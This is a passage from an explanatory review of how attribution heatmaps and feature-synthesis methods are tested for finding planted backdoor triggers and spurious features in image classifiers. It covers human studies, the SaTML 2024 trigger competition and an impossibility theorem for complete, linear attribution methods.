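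The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods an advantage by testing them on 100 photos that already contained a patch trigger, using two networks. They scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its heatmap and a mask of the patch. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five more methods beat it by modest margins on average: the gradient, LIME, feature ablation and two other methods that work by altering the input. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did not beat it on average.

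This is a poor result for methods people use to explain networks, but the score penalizes some of them too harshly. Suppose a heatmap gives half of the patch's pixels a score of +1, the other half −1, and everything else 0. A person would see the patch at once, yet the heatmap's correlation with the mask is zero because the positive and negative scores cancel. Methods that score whole blocks of pixels, such as Occlusion and LIME, are less prone to this problem.

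Even two localization tests with planted triggers can disagree about the same method. Guided Grad-CAM had the best IoU on 11 of the 36 models in the study by Lin and colleagues, more than any other method, but it didn't beat the edge detector in the test by Casper and colleagues. This may be because the tests score heatmaps differently. A heatmap that only traces a trigger's outline gets a perfect box in Lin and colleagues' scoring, but it correlates poorly with the filled-in mask that Casper and colleagues use.

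### Naming a trigger that nobody has seen

Both studies begin with a photo that contains the trigger, so they test localization, meaning whether the method can point to the trigger. A photo in the second study has room for nine non-overlapping patches, so finding the trigger there amounts to choosing among roughly nine regions. A person might well do that without a heatmap, since a clownfish is easy to spot in a street scene.

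Discovering a trigger is a much more open task. An engineer with only the network and ordinary photos must name a trigger she has never seen, which could be anything a picture can show. Heatmaps of her photos can't highlight an object that isn't in them.

Feature synthesis avoids the problem by building pictures from scratch. If a network has learned to associate forks with the label "cicada", a picture optimized so that the network labels it "cicada" may contain something like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods of this kind and two of their own.

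The simplest methods maximize the class score alone, by adjusting either the picture's frequency components (Fourier) or a small network that generates the picture (CPPN). Each also has a variant that generates pictures that activate the ten internal neurons that contribute most to the class.

Adversarial patches are closer to the way a trigger works. The software looks for a patch δ that changes the prediction wherever it appears, by maximizing

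average of log P(target class | photo with δ pasted in) − λ · roughness of δ

over many photos and positions, where λ sets how strongly the method prefers smooth patches. A method called TABOR does something similar with extra penalties, for example on the size of the patch.

Patches made this way can look like colorful noise. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) therefore adjust the inner workings of an image generator instead of the pixels, to make the patches look more realistic. One version makes a single patch at a time, and the other, which the researchers developed for this study, retrains the generator to produce many.

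Their second new method, SNAFUE, ends with real photos:

1. It makes ten RFLA patches for the target class.
2. It searches about 265,000 small natural images for the 300 that produce the most similar activity inside the network. It skips any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels.
3. It pastes these 300 into test photos and keeps the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class the most.

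### The test with 1,000 people

For each trigger, participants saw ten pictures from one method and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers ran ten surveys with 100 people each, one for each of the nine methods and one that showed the pictures from all nine together. Nobody took more than one survey.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for each trigger type are averages over its four triggers.

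| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, internal neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, target class | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, internal neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, target class | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA, one patch at a time | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
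| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

On average, no method helped people identify even half of the triggers, but some results for individual triggers were near-perfect. With one RFLA version, 98% of participants recognized the fork, compared with 1% for the other version. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, at least one method led 69% or more of participants to the right answer.

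Choosing the best method for each of these eight triggers would therefore give a success rate of about 89%, but nobody knows in advance which method that is. Participants who saw the output of all nine methods at once succeeded only 70% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the best single method. The weaker images seem to have made the triggers harder to identify. For example, 86% of participants identified the donut from the retrained RFLA generator's output alone, but only 45% did when they saw the output of all nine methods.

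Every method failed on the style triggers. TABOR's 27% is probably luck, since its pictures look essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that participants who had to choose something picked the option with the closest texture. This can also push scores below chance. For example, no participant identified the wood grain trigger from two of the methods.

An engineer looking for a trigger has no list of eight options to choose from, and without one, a picture that looks slightly more like a fork than a spoon may not suggest either. The scores are therefore better evidence of which methods provide usable information than of how often people would find a trigger unaided.

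The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. Across the same nine methods, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was about 13%, no better than guessing, while people were right 29% of the time. Current models interpret images far better, so this result probably no longer holds for automated readers in general.

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution while requiring less, because it needs no photos of the trigger. Their conclusion is fair about what each kind of tool requires, but they scored heatmaps by correlation and synthesized pictures by human answers. No participant saw a heatmap, so the study doesn't show how any method's localization score relates to its usefulness to people.

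### The 2024 competition

The same benchmark became a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could win $4,000 for beating the 49% record on the 12 published triggers, again tested with 100 people choosing among eight options. They could also win $1,000 for each of four secret natural-feature triggers they found in the same network, using any method.

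The second task comes much closer to discovery because entrants had no list of options. They did know which class each secret trigger produced, for example that some object made the network label an image "lawn mower". The triggers were a spoon (lawn mower), a carrot (drum), a chair (coho salmon) and a potted plant (punching bag).

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the entries:

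- RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, improves on the retrained generator. It also compares the predictions of the backdoored network with those of a clean one, to see which classes the backdoor has made the network confuse.
- FEUD, which Moore and Shriver developed with colleagues, optimizes a patch, has a captioning tool describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly from the patch and the caption.
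- TextCAVs, by Nicolson, is a version of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept and no example images. A language model supplied a long list of concepts, and the method picked out those that mattered more to the backdoored network than to a clean one.
- Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimizes pixels with as few constraints as possible, so that the picture stays close to what the network really responds to. It often drew the ordinary features of the class instead of the trigger.

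A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE on the secret triggers only.

| Entry | Place in the test with people | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, new record | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | 39% in the 2023 study | 1 of 4 |

The winner of the multiple-choice test also found every secret trigger, but so did the third-place entry. In the 2023 study, 77% of answers about natural features were right with SNAFUE, nearly as many as with the best method. When the task was to name unknown natural features without a list, the entrant using SNAFUE got one out of four. Two of the wrong guesses, a barrel for the drum and boxing gloves for the punching bag, were related to the target class. One entrant and four triggers can't establish much, but this is the kind of gap to expect between recognizing an answer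 and coming up with it.

Another weakness of the multiple-choice contest is that entrants knew the 12 published triggers, so they could adjust their methods until the pictures looked right. They couldn't do this with the secret triggers, which are therefore better evidence even though there are so few.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers used a clean network for comparison. The engineer with the arthritis model doesn't have one, and if she did, she could deploy it instead. FEUD and Prototype Generation each found three triggers without a clean network, so their results are a better guide to her situation.

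She also wouldn't know the target class. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a way around this, which is to search for a trigger for every output label and flag any label whose trigger fools the network more often than a set threshold. This can produce many false alarms in a large classifier. With 1,000 classes and a 1% chance of a false alarm for each, a network with no backdoor would produce about ten.

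No later study appears to have repeated the test with new participants. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, discusses FEUD and the survey of 100 people. Most of that program aimed instead to have software decide whether a model contains a backdoor. Its competitive rounds favored trigger inversion, which works backward from the model to a trigger, much as feature synthesis does. Such a detector can succeed without producing anything a person would recognize. The report also warns that techniques that work on images often fail on language, where a trigger can be an abstract idea.

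### Planted triggers and natural flaws

All of these tests may be too easy, because researchers plant triggers that people can see and recognize, and networks tend to learn them very strongly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real debugging may be much harder.

They used SNAFUE on an ordinary network, with no backdoor, to look for natural images that would make it mistake clothing for something in traffic, such as a street sign. Only one of 1,000 candidate images fooled the network on at least half of the test photos, whereas the planted patches fooled the backdoored network on more than 90%.

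But the strength of a trigger doesn't explain which ones people found. Natural-feature triggers were by far the weakest, yet participants who saw all the pictures identified them most often. Almost nobody identified the style triggers, which worked nearly every time. Whether the method can draw the trigger as a recognizable object seems to matter more. The answer options may also have contributed, since they were words for natural features and pictures for the other types. A strong flaw can therefore be very hard to find, as the blurred backgrounds in the earlier X-ray and dog studies also suggest.

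Planted triggers are also easier to find because they have nothing to do with the target class. A fork in a picture of a cicada is odd enough that a user would look for an explanation, but a user could easily take a cactus in a picture of a gila woodpecker for part of a good picture, since the bird lives among cacti.

Some methods may even discard such evidence. SNAFUE skips images that the network already associates with the target class, and FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalize patches that resemble that class. This makes sense for backdoors, because the trigger is meant to be something unrelated to the target class. But a network that recognizes wolves by snow might well label a picture of snow "wolf", and SNAFUE would then skip it. A change that improves a method's score on backdoors could therefore make it worse at finding spurious correlations.

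Planted triggers are in one way harder to find than accidental flaws, because they are absent from ordinary test photos. A hospital tag usually appears in at least some of the X-rays that an engineer already has, so she can find it by searching her data well, without any feature synthesis. The two kinds of flaw can also overlap. Reese and colleagues report that networks often learn shortcuts on their own, such as linking cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. They also report that some of the program's methods can help find these shortcuts.

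Failure on these tests is more informative than success. If a heatmap misses a large patch that caused the error it is meant to explain, it probably won't reveal a faint one, assuming the score was accurate. Finding the fork shows only that a method can find a distinct object with a strange effect, so an engineer worried about subtler flaws would need to test the method on those.

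## Studies that measured benchmark scores and usefulness together

A few research teams have scored heatmaps with a benchmark and also tested them with people. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, although none of the teams asked people to search for an unknown flaw. Participants instead judged whether a classifier was right, predicted its answers or identified emotions in photos of faces.

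### Judging whether a classifier is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to accept or reject the labels that a classifier gave to photos. About half of the users judged photos from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The others judged dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it, and most users also had one of four aids:

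- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (EP), a method that looks for the small set of pixels that raises the class score the most
- a heatmap from an object finder, software that marks the most eye-catching object in a photo without using the classifier
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on ordinary photos.

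| Aid | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| EP | 86.7 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Object finder | 83.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Similar training images | 89.3 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

Neither attribution method helped users catch wrong labels. Users accepted more labels with both methods, which helps only when the label is right. Users who saw EP heatmaps of dogs caught only 32.5% of the wrong labels, fewer than users with no aid. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the heatmaps often covered much of the dog's body without highlighting a feature that distinguishes breeds.

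On ImageNet, users with the object finder did not differ significantly in accuracy from users with Grad-CAM or EP. The object finder uses no information about the classifier, so there is little sign that users gained from what the other two heatmaps showed about it. The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six with similar training images 76.7%, but these groups are very small.

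To compare usefulness with benchmark scores, the researchers used the 150 photos in each collection that the classifier had labeled correctly. They scored each heatmap with the pointing game, IoU and the pass-or-fail box test. They then correlated each score with how often users made the right decision about that photo, separately for Grad-CAM and EP.

For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 with the pointing game, 0.22 with IoU and 0.15 with the box test. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. With 150 photos, a correlation has to exceed about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level, so the Grad-CAM correlations with the pointing game and IoU are significant, but even the larger one accounts for only about 5% of the variation between photos.

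These correlations are across images rather than methods, so they can't show which method to choose. They also leave out the photos the classifier got wrong, which matter most for finding flaws. When every label is correct, accepting is always right, so the correlation only measures whether people accept more readily when the heatmap covers the object. A heatmap that encouraged people to accept everything would lead to correct decisions on these photos and wrong ones on the classifier's mistakes. The misclassified photos were excluded because the human-drawn boxes mark the true class, while the heatmap for a wrong label explains a different one.

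The correlations may also be too low, because only about two users with a given aid judged each photo. Suppose the true chance of a correct decision averages 89% and varies between photos with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure). The variance between photos is then 0.01. With two users per photo, chance adds a variance of about 0.044, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.01 / 0.054) ≈ 0.43 × true correlation

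A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.22, which is what the researchers found for IoU.

They had also dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study, because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. The two remaining methods were already among the best on localization benchmarks. A benchmark that ranked the noisy methods last would have made a useful prediction, but the study couldn't show this because it left those methods out.

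### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six attribution methods in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Participants who had worked out what the classifier relied on should have been able to predict its answers.

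The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed the results of 723 who passed their attention checks, about 30 for each method and task. Some participants learned without heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps that ignored the classifier. The score for a method after K examples is

Utility-K = accuracy of people who learned with explanations / accuracy of people who learned without them

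In the first session with wolves and huskies, people with Grad-CAM were right 77.6% of the time and people without explanations 55.7%, so the score is 1.39. The overall Utility score combines the three sessions, and a value of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

The researchers chose three tasks. The first used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, much like the one that Ribeiro and colleagues built. The second used a classifier that distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople struggle to tell apart. The third used an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

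| Method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The result for wolves and huskies is the best evidence in these studies that heatmaps can help people understand a flaw. Across the three sessions, people with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 82% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62% for people without explanations. Half of the classifier's answers in this task were wrong, so being able to tell wolves from huskies didn't help people predict them.

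The study by Colin and colleagues is also stronger evidence than the original test by Ribeiro and colleagues. Ribeiro's students judged the same predictions before and after they saw explanations, so some of the increase in how many mentioned snow might have come from seeing the pictures a second time. Colin and colleagues used separate groups, and their control group rules out the possibility that any colorful overlay makes people pay more attention. As in the original test, though, participants didn't have to find revealing images themselves.

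Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for wolves and huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The rank correlation between the first two columns of the table is about −0.1, so knowing the best method for one task did not help identify the best method for the other.

The researchers suggest that which method works better depends on the size of the features the model uses. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins and edges, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurs together. A snowy background is large, and the plain gradient breaks it into scattered dots. If they are right, someone looking for a small hospital tag may need a different method from someone looking for a suspicious background.

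### Faithfulness scores and the "where" and "what" of an explanation

Colin and colleagues then compared the Utility scores with deletion scores. They found a weak relation that may even be negative. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted usefulness no better. The researchers plotted these results but didn't report correlation coefficients.

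They call the result alarming for the field because faithfulness scores drive much of the development of new methods. But a weak relation between deletion scores and usefulness doesn't show that faithfulness is useless, because deletion measures faithfulness imperfectly, and its ranking of methods can change depending on what replaces the deleted parts of the input.

The researchers also tested whether simpler heatmaps help more. They measured complexity by how well a heatmap compresses as an image file. For wolves and huskies, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. For leaves, the result was inconclusive. Complexity doesn't explain why the fox heatmaps failed, because they were no more complex than the others.

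Their preferred explanation is that attribution methods show where to look in an image but not what to look for. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier uses their shape, size or color. This matters a great deal when a viewer has to compare two pairs of fox ears, but little when the highlighted areas of the two classes look very different, such as snow and grass.

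To test this idea, they took patches from the areas that each method highlighted and used software to measure how similar the patches from the two classes looked. For wolves and huskies, the similarity ranged from 0.24 with Grad-CAM to 0.31 with Gradient × Input. For foxes, it was at least 0.38 with every method. They report that methods were less useful when the patches were more similar, with a strong correlation across all methods and tasks.

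In the wolf and husky task, the rank correlation between similarity and Utility, calculated from the published scores, is −0.99, so ranking the methods by this automatic score would have identified the best one. In the leaves task, the correlation is only −0.26. Integrated Gradients helped people significantly there even though its patches had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any in the fox task.

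The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence because there are only three tasks and they differ in many other ways. The researchers also tried several possible explanations on the same data, so one was more likely to fit by chance. Still, the idea is consistent with the earlier results on blurred backgrounds, where even a perfect heatmap could only show people the right area. A better localization or deletion score may not help at all with such flaws.

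### Recognizing emotions in masked faces

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed people and a network the same partly hidden photos of happy and angry faces. They ranked the pixels in each photo with three methods: the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They then hid all but the highest-ranked pixels, starting with 5% of the picture visible and ending with 60%. At each stage, 62 online participants answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". The network's performance at classifying the same photos served as the automatic benchmark.

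People did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the gradient. The difference was greatest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. No method clearly won on the benchmark, though the gradient scored highest at some stages. The researchers conclude that scores computed without people don't represent what makes an explanation useful.

However, recognizing an emotion is different from understanding the network. Guided Backpropagation tends to produce something like a line drawing, which shows a smile well. An edge detector might have done just as well, but the study didn't include one. Guided Backpropagation's first place is a poor reason to use it on X-rays, where it highlighted the hospital tag even when the model ignored it.

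The benchmark also had little chance of producing a clear ranking. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the network correctly classified about 59% of the full collection of 45 angry and 69 happy faces. Answering "happy" every time would have got 61% right. When a network performs this poorly on unmasked faces, its accuracy on masked ones reveals little about heatmap quality. The experiment also used only ten faces.

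In the longer account, when the network was wrong, people who saw Guided Backpropagation's pixels gave the network's wrong answer more often than people who saw other methods' pixels. The researchers interpret this as people following the algorithm when it was wrong. A simpler explanation is that these participants chose "I don't know" much less often, so they gave more answers, both right and wrong.

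Two newer studies also found little agreement between different kinds of evaluation. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation using automatic scores and the opinions and task performance of 166 participants. The best method depended on which of these three kinds of evaluation they used. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate heatmaps of deliberately distorted images. The ratings of three methods had only limited rank correlations with insertion and deletion scores. Ratings are an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because people can give a useful heatmap a low rating or like explanations that make their decisions worse.

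### Trend tests

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favorable result and introduces a new kind of faithfulness benchmark. The paper first shows why a new one was needed. On two collections of color photos, for most of the attribution methods, removing a random 10% of the pixels lowered the network's confidence more than removing the 10% the method ranked highest. On one of the collections, a detector for unfamiliar images flagged 64% of the altered photos, compared with 10% of the originals.

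Their trend tests avoid removing pixels. Each test creates a gradual change and checks whether the heatmaps change with it:

1. In the first test, the researchers train a backdoor into a network step by step and save copies along the way. As the trigger gains influence over the output, more of it should appear among the top-ranked pixels.
2. In the second, they stamp a growing part of the trigger onto an image, from 10% to 100%. The heatmap should again cover more of the trigger as the network's response increases.
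3. The third test uses ordinary training without a backdoor. When the training error stops changing much, the top-ranked pixels should also settle down.

Each test's score is the correlation between the two trends. In one example of the first test, the gradient scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607. Across ten methods and several kinds of data, Integrated Gradients and its combination with SmoothGrad-Squared did well most consistently. The third test depends on a doubtful assumption, because a network can start to rely on different features while its error barely changes.

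He and colleagues then checked whether trend tests could help someone choose a method for finding spurious correlations. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. The combined method scored better than Integrated Gradients on the trend tests. Its explanations also matched a mask of the background much more closely, with an SSIM of 0.81 against 0.25. The researchers conclude that trend tests can help users select better explanation methods.

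But this check included no people and only two methods, and two rankings of two methods agree half the time by chance. The mask is also questionable, because highlighting the animal or the airplane earns no credit. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's predictions followed the background in only about 65% of the pictures, so it must also have used the objects. Integrated Gradients highlighted both the airplane and the sky, which may have accurately shown what the network used.

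The result also seems inconsistent with the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues. On a very similar task with birds and dogs, Integrated Gradients matched the background mask best of all 15 methods, and SmoothGrad-Squared was one of the two worst. The combined method is not identical to SmoothGrad-Squared, but such a complete reversal suggests that SSIM depends heavily on details such as how the software scales a heatmap.

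### How many methods a study needs

A weak correlation in a small study is easy to mistake for evidence that there is no relation. Suppose researchers rank n methods by benchmark score and again by usefulness. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With six methods, as in the study by Colin and colleagues, the formula for ρ becomes 1 − Σd²/35. Six methods have 720 possible orders. One matches the benchmark ranking exactly, five differ from it by one swap of neighbors, and six differ by two separate swaps, which give a Σd² of 4 and a ρ of 0.89. A random order would therefore agree with the benchmark at least this well in 12 of 720 cases (1.7%), or 3.3% if equally strong disagreement also counts. The next lower value of ρ, 0.83, has a probability of 5.8% on the same two-sided count, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

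A benchmark could thus swap three pairs of neighboring methods and still be very useful, yet the result would not be statistically significant. If a study of six methods finds a Pearson correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.6, a study of that size has only about a one in four chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 20 methods.

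The table applies the same reasoning to the studies that ranked methods or correlated scores.

| Study | What the comparison runs across | Number | What significance requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Images, for one method at a time | 150 | Correlation above 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Colin and colleagues | Methods, within a task | 6 | Rank correlation of at least 0.89 | Weak, perhaps negative |
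| Biessmann and Refiano | Methods | 3 | Impossible, since identical rankings occur by chance one time in six | Clear ranking by people, none by the benchmark |
| Kares and colleagues | Methods | 3 | Impossible, for the same reason | Different winners |
| He and colleagues | Methods, without people | 2 | Impossible, since identical rankings occur by chance half the time | Same winner |

Colin and colleagues plotted all three tasks together, which gives 18 points instead of six. The extra points help less than new methods would, because the same six methods appear three times and each task has its own level of usefulness. Errors in measuring usefulness also make a real link between benchmark scores and usefulness harder to detect. For example, the six usefulness scores on the leaves task all lie between 1.05 and 1.13, and with about 30 people per method, much of that difference could be chance.

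These studies therefore can't rule out a moderate link between benchmark scores and usefulness. A very strong, general link is unlikely, though, because the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in two different tasks.

### Changing the benchmark score directly

Studies that compare real methods include only a few of them, and those methods differ in more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM and gradient heatmaps also differ in sharpness, clutter and detail, so one may be more useful for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by creating their own heatmaps and varying only how accurate they were.

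They generated curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random, then added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random position in each curve. A simulated AI labeled a curve "A" if the added feature was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. The added feature was hard to find without help because the random parts of the curve contained peaks and valleys of similar size. An accurate heatmap marked the added feature's position but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

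The researchers lowered the heatmaps' accuracy by moving the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added feature. This percentage is essentially a localization score set by hand. Each of the 200 online participants saw heatmaps of one accuracy level. They practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

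| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy of predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate heatmaps improved people's predictions, and because the researchers assigned the accuracy levels at random, this is good evidence that the accuracy caused the improvement. Raising the overlap from 70% to 85% significantly improved predictions, but raising it from 55% to 70% did not. For that lower step, the researchers could rule out an improvement of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

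An uneven relation like this could explain some of the weak correlations in earlier studies. If all the methods in a comparison score below the level at which heatmaps start to help, their benchmark scores won't predict usefulness, even though a much better method would help people. Baer and colleagues also note that the methods in earlier studies often had very similar benchmark scores.

Heatmap accuracy, measured by overlap, accounts for only about 13% of the variation between participants, a figure calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Even with perfect heatmaps, some people predicted nearly every label and others did no better than guessing. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the heatmaps were fully accurate, so users of a poor method can't easily tell how little they have understood.

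The task is artificial, and participants could use only the curves and heatmaps. With photos, people can also use their knowledge of the world to make up for a poor heatmap or to reject a good one. The simulated AI had no flaw for them to find, and the 20 practice curves with feedback gave participants more guidance than a developer usually has.

The last column of the table is closest to the task of the engineer with the X-rays, who must be able to say what the model relies on. About 30% of participants in the two most accurate groups named the right pattern, compared with 6% in the other two. Even with perfect heatmaps, 37 of 51 people did not name it, and some of them had predicted the AI's answers accurately.

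## What can be proved about detecting spurious features from attributions

When one attribution method fails in an experiment, another method or another way of reading the scores might still work. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. No rule for interpreting such a method's scores for one input, without other information, can guarantee better results than random guessing about how the model's output near that input depends on a feature.

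The proof concerns whether a model depends on a feature, such as a hospital tag, not whether that dependence is a flaw.

### Completeness and linearity

The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(baseline)

SHAP usually compares the input with a collection of baseline inputs, and then the average output over that collection replaces f(baseline).

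Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of their scores. The proof needs this only for additive models, which add up one function per feature. In an additive model, each feature's score has to come from its own function alone. Completeness then fixes the score:

aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(baselineⱼ)

Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values both have these properties, so with the same single baseline they give identical scores on every additive model. They can differ on other models, such as min(x₁, x₂), but *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker confirmation than an engineer might think.

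### Same score, different behavior

Suppose one feature is the brightness of the hospital tag, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the tag in this X-ray has a brightness of 2. The engineer wants to know whether the model's output would change if the brightness varied between 1.5 and 2.5. The table lists five functions that could describe the tag's contribution to the output.

| Function of brightness x | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Score | Behavior between 1.5 and 2.5 |
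|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | constant |
| min(x, 2 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | constant |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |

The tag can score 0 whether the model ignores it or responds strongly to it. It can score 1 whether the output rises, falls or stays the same as the tag gets brighter. The other features' scores don't help distinguish these five cases, because the rest of the model can be the same in all of them.

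These functions are all ordinary. For positive x, the third is the small network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue for Integrated Gradients. They wanted the score to reflect the whole change from the baseline, and it does, but the engineer is asking about a different part of the curve.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the interpretation of scores as a test that answers "depends" or "doesn't depend". Its sensitivity is the chance that it answers "depends" when the model does depend on the feature near the input. Its specificity is the chance that it answers "doesn't depend" when the model doesn't. Both figures refer to the model in the class on which the test does worst. For every complete and linear method, and every test based on its scores,

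sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution scores and answers "depends" 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time when the model depends on the feature and 30% of the time when it doesn't. These two rates add up to 1, so no test can guarantee a higher total than guessing does.

The result requires that part of the baseline lie outside the neighborhood being asked about, and that the class of models be rich enough to combine different behavior inside the neighborhood with suitable adjustments outside it. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces are rich enough, and ReLU networks compute such functions.

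The proof constructs two models that the scores can't tell apart:

1. Choose two functions of the feature that have the same value at the input. One is constant in the neighborhood and the other is not.
2. Build two additive models that use these functions and are otherwise identical. By linearity, every other feature gets the same score in both.
3. By completeness, the feature's own score is its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. The values at the input already match, so only the averages can differ.
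4. Change one function outside the neighborhood until the averages match as well.
5. The two models now have identical scores, so any test answers "depends" with the same probability q for both. Its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

The adjustment in step 4 can be small. If the averages differ by 0.09 and 90% of the baseline data lies outside the neighborhood, shifting the function by 0.1 there is enough. The same argument applies to other questions about local behavior, such as whether a loan applicant would do better with a higher or lower value of some feature.

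### Benchmarks that reward completeness

One of the faithfulness measures described earlier checks for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated Gradients passes this check for all five functions in the table, but the engineer can't answer the question from its scores for any of them. The plain gradient fails the check on min(x, 1), because it gives the tag a score of 0 when the output differs from the baseline by 1. But it correctly shows that small changes in brightness have no effect. A benchmark that rewards completeness would therefore score the wrong method higher for this question.

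*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* argues that completeness gives every score a concrete meaning, as a share of the total change in output. This helps when the baseline represents the comparison the user cares about. If the engineer uses the same X-ray without the tag as her baseline, and treats the tag as one feature, a complete method must give the tag a score equal to the difference in output between the two X-rays. The theorem doesn't apply to that comparison, but she could get the same number without an attribution method by running the model on both X-rays.

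### Repeated model queries

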